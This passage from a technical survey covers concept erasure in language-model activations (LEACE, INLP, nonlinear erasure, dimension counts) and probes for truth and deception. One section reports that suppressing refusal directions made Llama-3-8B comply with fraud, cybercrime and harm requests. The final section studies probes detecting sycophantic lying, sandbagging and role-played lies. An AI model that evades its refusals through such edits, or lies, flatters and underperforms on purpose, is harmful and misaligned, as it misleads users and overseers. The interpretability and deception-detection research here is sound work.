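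The concept determines the pattern to subtract, but any weight vector a that gives the mean difference Δ a non-zero score will work. Projection subtracts a, so it works only if a is parallel to Δ. Schur complement deflation subtracts the loading Ca, where C is the covariance matrix, so it works only if Ca is parallel to Δ. If C is invertible, a must then be proportional to C⁻¹Δ, the direction of the least-squares probe.

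Real probes come close to this condition but don't meet it exactly. Among the 150 probes described earlier, the median cosine between loading and mean difference was 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. Schur complement deflation can magnify this mismatch when a probe's weight vector points in a very different direction from its loading. In one model, the median cosine between weight vector and loading was only 0.30. At that value, deflation can magnify the mismatch by a factor of 3.3, so in the worst case 47 percent of the mean difference's length would remain. A researcher can avoid this by using the probe for the score but subtracting along Δ itself, scaled so that a·b = 1.

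### The LEACE formula

Many weight vectors meet the condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least. If the subtracted pattern is Δ/(a·Δ), the average squared change is

|Δ|² · aᵀCa / (a·Δ)².

The edit is small when the score varies little overall but differs a lot between the classes. It is smallest when a = C⁻¹Δ, which is again the least-squares probe. The length of Δ enters only as a constant factor, so the best choice of a doesn't depend on how we measure distance. Belrose and colleagues prove this for every distance that comes from an inner product.

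Their published formula looks different. Let m be the average activation, σ the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the label, and H the matrix C^(−1/2), so that HH = C⁻¹. Then

r(x) = x − H⁻¹QH(x − m),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the line through Hσ. The formula has three steps:

1. Subtract the average and multiply by H. This "whitening" gives every direction a variance of 1.
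2. Keep only the part along Hσ, the direction that correlates with the label.
3. Multiply by H⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract the result from x.

For a yes/no label, this reduces to Schur complement deflation. The projection is Q = HσσᵀH/(σᵀC⁻¹σ), so H⁻¹QH = σσᵀC⁻¹/(σᵀC⁻¹σ). Now write w for the least-squares probe C⁻¹σ. Then σ = Cw, and the denominator is wᵀCw, which is the variance s of the probe's score. Substituting gives

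r(x) = x − (Cw/s) · (w·(x − m)),

which is the data form of Schur complement deflation at w.

The probe's score can stand in for the label because the error in the least-squares prediction of the label is uncorrelated with every coordinate. So once the activations are uncorrelated with the prediction, they are also uncorrelated with the label. The score n + z from the mean difference can't stand in for the label in this way, because its error as a predictor of truth still correlates with the coordinates.

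A method from He and colleagues subtracts from each activation what its label predicts, so it needs the label of every activation it edits. LEACE needs labels only for fitting, but its edit is larger. If the probe explains a share R² of the label's variance, the average squared change is 1/R² times what it would be with known labels. When the probe explains a quarter of the variance, the average squared change is four times as large.

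LEACE is a projection, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it is usually oblique. An orthogonal projection moves each point at right angles to the surface where it lands. LEACE moves points along Δ, onto the surface where the probe's score is constant. This movement is at right angles to the surface only if w and Δ are parallel, which means Δ is an eigenvector of C. The projection is orthogonal in the whitened coordinates and usually becomes oblique when the whitening is undone.

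Guardedness fixes the direction that erasure must remove, but not the surface to project onto. The best surface is usually not perpendicular to that direction, so the best projection is usually not orthogonal. Earlier researchers had assumed that erasure should use orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest place on a given surface, but that reasoning applies only once the surface is fixed.

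### Four edits of one example

Each of the four edits tried earlier on the truth-and-style example is the first or only step of a known method:

| | Projection | Schur complement deflation |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean difference (1, 0)** | Mean Projection: leaves (0, n); truth readable at 50% (chance); change 2 | First PLS step: leaves (0, (n − z)/2); truth readable at 84%; change 2.5 |
| **Best probe (1, −1)** | First INLP step: leaves (n + z/2, n + z/2); truth readable at 69%; change 0.5 | LEACE: leaves (n, n); truth readable at 50% (chance); change 1 |

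"Change" is the mean squared distance between the original and edited activations. Both edits that erase truth subtract along (1, 0), as the rule requires, but Mean Projection makes the larger change because it also removes style from the first coordinate. Belrose and colleagues illustrate the advantage of oblique projections with almost the same example, using a coin flip instead of n, and get the same changes of 2 and 1.

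The first INLP step changes the activations least but leaves truth partly readable. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) repeats the step because removing one classifier's direction is often not enough. It explains that several directions can each capture part of the relation between activations and label. The example shows that one step can be insufficient even when the data contain a single truth signal, because the classifier's weight vector is not that signal's loading.

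The first PLS step changes the activations most and still fails to erase truth, because it subtracts along (1, ½).

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced Mean Projection as an alternative to INLP. In the paper's tests, one projection was enough to remove linear separability, and it changed the rest of the space less than INLP did. Belrose and colleagues later proved that Mean Projection always achieves linear guardedness. The proof also covers directional ablation when the direction is the mean difference of the same activations, since the formula is the same. It doesn't cover a direction computed from one layer or data set and removed from another, because the mean difference in the second may point in a different direction.

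### Early tests of LEACE

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT's activations for short biographies, with gender as the concept to remove. LEACE changed the activations only slightly, and afterward logistic-regression classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. RLACE, an earlier method that uses gradient descent to search for a projection, came close to the same result but took about 100 times as long.

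The edit lowered an existing profession classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited activations. The edit had removed all covariance with gender across the full set of biographies, but it evidently left differences between women and men within professions.

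Another test removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from one BERT layer at a time and measured how well the model still predicted masked words. Removing it had only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. Previous work had found that linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. A model therefore may not depend on a concept most in the layer where a probe reads it most easily.

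They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes the activations in all later layers, so they fitted LEACE to the first layer, applied it, ran the next layer on the edited activations and fitted LEACE again. For comparison, they used SAL (spectral attribute removal), which projects out the span of the differences between class averages. For a yes/no concept, SAL is identical to Mean Projection. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text:

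| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL both remove all the linear information about parts of speech from the fitting data, so the difference between their results mostly measures damage to other information. Some of the difference may also come from LEACE's correction for the average activation, which this version of SAL lacked. Still, the comparison agrees with the two-coordinate example, where Mean Projection removes style along with truth. Someone who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech.

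LEACE may have led to an overestimate too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than guessing from token frequencies, which requires no knowledge of grammar. So some of their loss probably came from activations that later layers could not process properly. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a small random subspace contains little of the activations' variance.

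Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, tested LEACE on GPT-2 and Llama 2 without training new probes. They measured how much the models' own next-word probabilities still depended on a concept after LEACE was applied. To keep correlated features from distorting the result, they combined the remaining part of each activation with concept parts from other activations. By this measure, LEACE removed 76 to 78 percent of the information about whether an English verb is singular or plural, and 57 percent for grammatical gender in French. The average over all models and concepts, which also included opinions in restaurant reviews, was 64 percent. The researchers could not tell whether the rest survived because LEACE had picked up correlated features or because the models encode the concepts nonlinearly.

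### What nonlinear probes still find

Two classes with equal averages can still differ greatly. If true statements always score 0 on a coordinate and false ones score −1 or +1 equally often, both classes average 0. LEACE then has nothing to remove, even though the square of the coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

LEACE removes a concept completely when the two classes have the same shape and differ only by a shift, as in the truth-and-style example. Cancelling this shift, Δ, makes the classes identical, so no probe can tell them apart. In real activations, a nonlinear probe can still succeed after LEACE by using differences in shape, such as one class being more spread out than the other.

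Whether this matters depends on how the activations are used next. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could in principle use what LEACE leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues thought linear erasure might be enough in practice, because networks often seem to represent features in linear subspaces. For privacy, however, an attacker may be free to train any classifier. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, a 2026 paper on editing concepts, uses both linear and nonlinear probes for this reason and warns against reading low linear leakage as complete removal.

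Nonlinear erasure has proved much harder. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared methods on biographies labelled by gender and tweets labelled by race, using dialect as a proxy. After the best earlier method, nonlinear probes still beat chance by 12 to 14 percentage points on a fine-tuned BERT and by 8 to 12 points on the original BERT. Their method, Obliviator, brought the probes close to chance. It repeatedly trains a network to reduce HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that in theory is zero only if the activations and the label are independent.

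Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, stay closer to deflation. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that gives the classes the same distribution, not just the same average. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Matching distributions alone was poor at removing strong linear signals, so they added a version that first runs LEACE (adjusted to be an orthogonal projection) and then matches the distributions in the remaining space.

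In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the activations and a second rebuilds them. The second network also receives the concept label, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain the label. A penalty on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, discourages the first network from storing the label anyway.

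All three methods have results for BERT on the biographies. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first four rows below, and Simai and colleagues the last three:

| Activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
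| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% |

In Saillenfest and Lemberger's data, chance accuracy for predicting gender is 53.5 percent. LEACE removes one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations and lowers profession accuracy by one or two points. Hiding gender from nonlinear probes with a projection required discarding more than 600 dimensions and lowered profession accuracy by over 14 points. The autoencoder lowered it by only about 6 points, so the earlier methods caused much of the larger loss, rather than an unavoidable conflict between gender and profession.

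The advantage of a projection also varies with the data. On the tweets, LEOPARD did worse than KRaM both at hiding race (57.2 against 53.7 percent accuracy in predicting it) and at preserving sentiment (70.2 against 73.9 percent). Saillenfest and Lemberger see this as a limit of linear projections for concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly.

Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more profession information in activations from Llama and DeepSeek models than in those from BERT or GPT-2. They attribute this to better separation of concepts in more capable models. If they are right, how much other information is lost when a concept is erased depends partly on the model, and results from BERT may overstate this loss for newer models.

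### How much an edit can preserve

Even a perfect method has to lose something. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, prove an upper bound using information theory. Let X be the original activation, A the concept and Z the edited activation. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the information that Z retains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The bound holds because Z depends on A only through X, so Z's information about X equals its information about X and A together. That total is the sum of Z's information about A, which is zero, and its information about X given A, which cannot exceed H(X | A).

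Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two true and two false. Together they contain 2 bits of information, one of which is truth, so perfect erasure can keep at most 1 bit. It reaches this limit by merging each true activation with a different false one. But if the two true activations are equally common and the two false ones make up 90 and 10 percent of the false cases, this merging would leak information about truth, because the merged activations would occur at different rates in true and false cases. Some random mixing can still make the erasure perfect, but it loses more information.

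Chowdhury and colleagues therefore reach the bound only when the classes have matching probabilities, no activation belongs to both classes, and the number of possible activations is finite. In their simulations, INLP and LEACE kept much of the other information but leaked the concept, while the nonlinear methods FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but lost much of the rest. Their own method reached the bound when the probabilities matched. On real embeddings they had to estimate the probabilities from samples, which they suspect caused a slight loss of other information.

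Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, extends this approach to continuous activations. The ideal edit uses a separate, reversible map for each class to send every class to the same distribution. Choosing the right map requires knowing the activation's class. Real classes overlap, so a classifier sometimes chooses the wrong map, and the resulting distributions don't match exactly.

Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder would reach the same bound if it rebuilt every activation perfectly and the compressed versions were fully independent of the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. When it isn't, some of the other information also reveals the concept, so no method can remove the concept completely and keep all the other information. Training is also not guaranteed to achieve perfect rebuilding and full independence, so the evidence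 that the method works on real activations comes from the probes and dependence tests that Simai and colleagues tried.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that nobody can feasibly hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like an encrypted message, which standard probes would miss but someone with the key could read. The newer theorems don't refute the conjecture, because they assume either known probabilities or a training run that reaches its ideal solution.

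## Repeated removal: what it counts and what it damages

LEACE hides a yes/no concept from linear probes with a single edit. INLP, an older method, removes one direction after another, sometimes hundreds. The number of rounds depends partly on the coordinates, the amount of data and the stopping rule, though some researchers have read it as the number of dimensions a concept has. The extra rounds can damage information unrelated to the concept.

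### The INLP loop

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) repeats the probe-and-project step from the previous section. For a yes/no concept, each round works like this:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on the current activations.
2. If the probe does no better than always guessing the more common label, stop.
3. Otherwise, add its weight vector to a list.
4. Remove from the original activations everything that lies in the span of the listed vectors.

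*Null It Out* adds up the matrices that project onto the individual weight vectors, then keeps only the directions that the sum maps to zero. This avoids the rounding errors that would build up from multiplying the projection matrices of all the rounds. The published algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input, and the original experiments fixed it in advance.

The first of those experiments, in 2020, tried to remove gender from word embeddings. The researchers took 7,500 words that leaned male, 7,500 that leaned female and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier could tell male from female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of removal its accuracy was 49.3 percent, though a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. Ten rounds lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and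 "man", lowered it only to 80.7 percent.

Another experiment used 300 rounds of INLP to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095. That many rounds can remove up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE removes one. But INLP's task was harder here because the aim was to hide gender within professions as well as across the whole data set, so each round trained its probe on a single, randomly chosen profession.

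Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared these 35 rounds with a single mean projection and found that most of INLP's effects on the word embeddings appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender in them.

### Rounds as dimensions

*Null It Out* concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) drew a similar conclusion about how video models represent the direction in which an object moves. They trained one probe after another, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, until new probes failed. They found tens of components and concluded that the models spread motion over many features instead of storing it in a few variables. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used the same kind of count for whether a video is physically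 possible. It found about two or three directions, which it offers as a reason why steering with a single vector worked.

The truth-and-style example shows what is wrong with this inference. A single number, z, generates truth, yet INLP counts two directions:

| | Original activations | Whitened activations |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (n + z, n) | (z, n) |
| First probe | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| After round 1 | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | (0, n) |
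| Truth still readable at | 69% | 50% (chance) |
| Second probe | (1, 1) | None |
| After round 2 | (0, 0) | – |
| Rounds counted | 2 | 1 |

The whitened version replaces the first coordinate with the difference between the two. This loses no information, since adding the second coordinate back restores the original. Because z and n are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, the probe's weight vector now points along truth's loading, and one projection removes truth completely. In the original coordinates, removing what is left of truth in the second round requires deleting the one remaining direction, which also contains all the information about style.

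In the word-embedding experiment, the researchers also labelled each word's gender using a single number, its score along the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". The 35 rounds are therefore not evidence that the labels had many dimensions, though gender in language may well be more complicated than one direction.

### The same data in other coordinates

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns this objection into theorems. In its main construction, S and N are independent and normally distributed, the label is the sign of S, and the activation is (S + aN, N). With a = 1, this is nearly the truth-and-style example. Changing a only changes the coordinates, because one can recover S and N from the activation for any value of a.

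Two sensible measures of the concept's dimension equal one for every a. The first is the number of linear scores needed to predict the label as well as the full activation does. The second is the rank of the smallest linear edit that makes the activation independent of the label. The INLP count, however, is one when a = 0 and two for every other value of a.

The proof uses the condition from the previous section that projecting out a probe erases the concept only if the probe is parallel to the mean difference. Here the mean difference points along (1, 0) and the least-squares probe along (1, −a), so they are parallel only when a = 0. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the probe points along (1 + λ, −a), which for nonzero a still isn't parallel to the mean difference at any finite λ.

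Without a penalty, the share of the label's variance that a linear probe can still explain after the first round is

(2/π) · a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²).

This is at most 12.7 percent, at a = 1, and 0.6 percent at a = 0.1. So the count jumps from one to two as soon as a differs from zero, although the leftover information grows smoothly from zero. A practical stopping rule with a threshold would ignore a very small remainder.

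The discrepancy can be larger when the concept involves more numbers. Jin and colleagues ran a simulation with eight coordinates and a concept generated by two numbers. A loop that removed one direction at a time counted two directions in rotated coordinates, but all eight in every one of the 200 stretched coordinate systems they tried.

They also tested the stopping rule that Joseph and colleagues had used. The simulated activations had four coordinates and encoded an angle through its sine and cosine. Each probe predicted both numbers, and each round removed two directions, so one round should have been enough. A round counted if the probe explained at least 10 percent of the variance in held-out data and was off by no more than 80 degrees on average. The table shows the average count over 20 runs, which stopped after eight rounds at most, and how many runs counted at least two:

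| Data points | Unmixed (a = 0) | Mixed (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.80 (45% of runs) | 1.85 (40%) |
| 1,000 | 1.00 (0%) | 2.95 (75%) |
| 4,000 | 1.00 (0%) | 5.75 (100%) |

With more data, the count for the unmixed activations settles at one, while the count for the mixed activations moves further from one. An average of 5.75 rounds would mean more than eleven directions in a space that has only four. The average could be this high because the procedure multiplies projections without making each new probe orthogonal to the earlier ones, so a later projection can restore part of what an earlier one removed.

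One remedy is to change the rule for measuring angles along with the coordinates. Jin and colleagues prove that the sequence of edits is then the same in every linear coordinate system, provided the probe and its penalty change accordingly. One such rule uses the exact covariance matrix to measure angles, which amounts to whitening first. The guarantee does not hold for common estimates that adjust the covariance matrix for small samples.

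But a stable count may not be informative. For a yes/no label, whitening makes the first round with a least-squares probe identical to LEACE. With unlimited data, the count is therefore one for every yes/no concept that a linear probe can detect at all, however the model represents it.

### A case study with images of hands

Jin and colleagues looked for the same effect in V-JEPA 2, a video model. The concept was whether a hand in a photograph is touching an object. They stretched the activations in some directions and shrank them in others, then standardised every coordinate, as researchers often do before training a probe. Before any removal, the probes' predictions were the same in all versions. After ten removals, a probe ranked a random image with contact above one without it this often:

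| Ratio of largest to smallest stretch | Correct rankings after ten removals |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 60% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 85% |

Twenty rotations of the activations left the results unchanged, as the theory predicts. Measuring angles with the exact covariance matrix also gave the same results for every version, with 52 percent correct after ten removals. A stricter test used a newly tuned probe trained on separate images for each version. Accuracy was then 67 percent for the original activations and 78 percent for a stretch ratio of 10, and the stretched version scored higher in all 25 comparisons.

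Limited data can also produce extra rounds. In another simulation, a label depended on exactly one of 1,024 coordinates. After a mean difference estimated from 100 examples was removed, a new probe still ranked 88 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 57 percent with 8,000 examples. A second round may therefore succeed only because the first estimate was imprecise.

The theorems cover only linear probes and linear edits. The image study centres on one model and one concept, and in its data set the presence of a labelled object almost determines whether there is contact. Jin and colleagues used the same validation images to choose settings and to measure results, so they call the study exploratory. The main test stretched the activations in five fixed ways, which is enough to show that the outcome can change but not how much it typically changes. Jin and colleagues did not rerun the loop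 on the activations that Joseph and colleagues had studied.

Joseph and colleagues have other evidence, including that steering the direction of motion requires dozens of dimensions. Jin and colleagues accept this as evidence about the model's own coordinates. Those coordinates may be worth studying, since a network's later computations can depend on them, but a count of dimensions should then be reported with the coordinates, probe, penalty and stopping rule that produced it. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), for example, uses a different estimator and reports 60 to 70 dimensions across a range of settings, noting that the number depends on the estimator and on a 98 percent threshold and is not a single true rank.

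### Orthogonal by construction

INLP's directions are orthogonal to one another because of how the procedure works, so their orthogonality is not evidence that they capture separate parts of a concept. After the first projection, every data point is orthogonal to the first weight vector. *Null It Out* proves that if the next probe's weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent on a convex loss, its weight vector is a weighted sum of those data points. It is therefore also orthogonal to the first weight vector, whatever the activations contain.

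Orthogonal weight vectors can still produce correlated scores. In the truth-and-style example, the two INLP directions are orthogonal: (1, −1) and (1, 1). Applied to the original activations, they give the scores z and 2n + z. These scores have variances of 1 and 5 and a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

Gram–Schmidt can mislead in the same way. It is designed to produce cosines near zero, and would do so even for directions as close together as warmth and empathy. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small language models, then orthogonalized the directions. The largest absolute cosine afterwards was 0.069, which they took as confirmation that the model itself represents the concepts orthogonally. Only the cosines from before orthogonalization could test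 that claim, and the paper reports none. Its results on which internal features drive the probes are unaffected, because Palit and colleagues used the uncorrected mean differences for those.

Probes trained separately avoid this problem, but random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees between two probes is weak evidence that their concepts occupy separate subspaces. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* reports an angle of 90.0 degrees between the directions for physical plausibility and for motion, and treats it as support for separate subspaces.

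### Accuracy below chance

INLP stops when a probe's accuracy falls to chance, but accuracy can fall much further. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, applied INLP to documents labelled as positive or negative, then cross-validated new probes, training them on part of the edited data and testing them on the rest. Accuracy dropped far below 50 percent within a few rounds. It fell to zero almost immediately for simple word-count features, while the drop took more rounds for BERT activations, especially in larger data sets.

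This happens because the projection depends on the labels of all the data points, including those later held out for testing. Suppose that after mean projection two true statements lie at −1 and 1 on some coordinate, and two false ones at −3 and 3. Both classes average 0. If we hold out the true statement at 1, the true average becomes −1 and the false average stays at 0. A classifier that chooses the nearer average therefore labels the held-out statement false. It also misclassifies each of the other three statements when that statement is the one held out.

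Johansson proves that after mean projection, this classifier never places a held-out point on the correct side of its boundary. At best the point lies exactly on the boundary, and in practice every such test gave zero accuracy.

The edited data can still reveal the labels, because points tended to lie next to points with the opposite label. Johansson could often recover the original classes perfectly by splitting the points into two groups so that the points within each group were as dissimilar as possible. This worked best when there were far more coordinates than data points. It even worked on random points with random labels, where there had been no concept to remove. Meanwhile, a standard measure of the difference between the two classes' distributions kept falling, which would have suggested that removal was succeeding.

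This problem matters most to people who want to publish an edited data set or run a statistical analysis on it. They can avoid it by fitting the projection on separate data. People who count INLP rounds need the same precaution, because below-chance accuracy on the edited data is weak evidence of whether the concept could still be read from new activations.

### Damage to other features

INLP can also corrupt a feature without deleting it. In the truth-and-style example, a classifier that reads style from the second coordinate initially gets exactly n. After the first round, that coordinate contains n + z/2, so the classifier's output now depends on truth as well.

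Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that similar damage can occur even when the probe does not need other features. They assume that some coordinates contain only the concept, others contain only a main task worth preserving, and the concept's coordinates are enough to classify every example correctly. Their probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the main-task coordinates also help separate those examples, tilting the boundary increases that distance, so the probe gives the main-task coordinates some weight.

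Projecting out this tilted vector mixes the concept into the main-task coordinates. In an extreme case, where the probe puts all its weight on the main task, the projection damages the main task and leaves the concept untouched. Later projections cannot repair this, and each one generally shortens the activations further, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

To test this, Kumar, Tan and Sharma started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept at all, so removing it should have made no difference. They kept the classifiers fixed while INLP edited the activations:

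- In a synthetic task, the classifier detected number words and INLP removed sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent, and it fell faster when number words and length were more strongly correlated.
- In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, INLP removed the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation tested, but not when the two labels were uncorrelated.
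- On two sets of tweets, removing the author's gender or race brought accuracy below 60 percent, again except when the labels were uncorrelated.

Stopping early was not a reliable solution, because it could make the classifier depend more on the concept. In the synthetic task, when the labels agreed in 80 percent of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started.

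These results also undermine amnesic probing, a common test of what a model relies on. Researchers remove a concept with INLP and treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using it. By that standard, the classifiers in these experiments would have appeared to use concepts they did not use.

Some of the damage is unavoidable when the labels are correlated, because the class averages must become equal in the main-task coordinates too. LEACE would therefore change those coordinates as well, but without removing the main task entirely.

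*Shielded Representations* (2023) offers another way to avoid the collapse. It uses a nonlinear probe and removes from each activation the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest at that point. Because this direction varies between activations, repeated edits don't reduce the rank of the whole data set.

### Uses that don't need a dimension count

INLP is still useful. *Null It Out* aimed to hide a concept from linear classifiers, and that goal doesn't depend on the number of rounds being meaningful. The number can also help design a control. For example, amnesic probing compares the effect of INLP with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

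*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) uses the directions that INLP removes to try to strengthen or weaken traits that a prompt has already asked for, such as answering with emoji. The method runs INLP on activations from prompts with and without the instruction, then splits each new activation into the part that INLP would remove and the rest. Multiplying the first part by a number above 1 should strengthen the trait, and a number below 1 should weaken it.

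In Llama-3-8B, this method lowered the emoji score by 54 percent or raised it by 71 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent for adding or subtracting the mean difference. But the mean difference reduced refusal by 22 percent, while the INLP directions reduced it by only 4 percent.

Malik and ElSherief also added the emoji directions one at a time. With the first direction alone, responses contained 9.5 emoji on average, and a probe already detected the trait perfectly. With all the directions, the average rose to 13.5, mostly by adding to the emoji already there. The later directions also began to erase information about the content of the request. So several directions can be better than one for steering, but the later ones may have little to do with the trait.

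The analysis of refusal used 22 directions. As more of these were suppressed, the model tended to start complying with requests about fraud or cybercrime earlier than with requests involving physical harm or harassment. This may mean that different directions govern different kinds of refusal. But each added direction also makes the edit larger, so some requests may simply need a stronger edit before the model complies.

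## Truth and deception directions

Researchers have disagreed about whether a language model has one general truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that it has both, along with directions that work for some kinds of statement but not all. They separated these directions with INLP, so their results depend on what deflation can show.

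### Ten kinds of truth and lying

Ying and colleagues assembled ten data sets, which they call domains:

- Five contain plain true and false statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ethical set has 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each.
- One contains sycophantic lies. The model first answers a science question, then gets the same question from a self-described expert who prefers another answer. If it switches to agree, that counts as a lie. The main model did so 8.5 percent of the time.
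- One is expectation-inverted. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie.
- Three come from earlier honesty tests: insider trading, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and role-played lies.

The main experiments trained logistic-regression probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the response. They measured performance by AUROC, the share of pairs of one honest and one dishonest example that a probe ranks correctly, where chance is 0.5.

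Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on one set of plain statements also worked on the other four, and on some of the honesty tests. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer also failed in the other direction, with the expectation-inverted probe scoring about 0.28 on plain statements. The true statements were the lies in that probe's training data, so a score this far below chance suggests that it partly detects literal truth.

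A probe trained on all ten domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-general truth directions exist but that training on a single domain fails to find them.

However, a joint probe can succeed even if the domains share no truth direction. Suppose truth z appears only in the first coordinate in domain A, (z, 0), and only in the second in domain B, (0, z). A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives no information about truth in B, but the joint probe (1, 1) gives z in both domains. More generally, if the ten mean differences between true and false statements are linearly independent, some vector gives true statements the higher average score in every domain. That condition is easy to meet with 8,192 coordinates, although noise may still make the probe inaccurate.

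Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what it encodes, so their joint probe qualifies even if it combines several domain-specific directions, as they suggest it may. Transfer from one domain to another is better evidence of a shared signal than the joint probe is. Judged by transfer, the five kinds of plain statement have a lot in common with each other but little with sycophantic lying.

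Some of this separation appears during post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on plain statements, excluding ethical ones, detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Two Qwen models showed the same change in the probes' alignment, but only with a stronger penalty on the probes' weights.

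### Why some probes transfer

To explain these results, Ying and colleagues compared the weight vectors a and b of each pair of probes with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa · bᵀCb),

where C is the covariance matrix of the test data. The top of the fraction is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations. The measure is therefore the correlation between the scores. The truth and style probes of the two-coordinate example, for instance, have an ordinary cosine of −0.71 but a score correlation of zero.

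Score correlation predicted transfer between domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some with excellent transfer, such as definitional to empirical (AUROC 0.99). The activations vary mainly in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two weight vectors can differ greatly in the other dimensions with almost no effect on the scores, but the ordinary cosine weights all dimensions equally.

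The close fit also follows from algebra. If b is the least-squares probe for the test domain, then Cb is the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the label. So aᵀCb is the covariance between a's score and the label, and the whole measure reduces to

r(a) / r(b),

where r is the correlation between a probe's score and the label. When b is nearly perfect on its own domain, r(b) is close to 1 and the measure is close to r(a), which is itself a measure of how well a transfers. With equally common classes and normally distributed scores of equal spread, a correlation of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.79, and a correlation of 0.71 gives 0.92.

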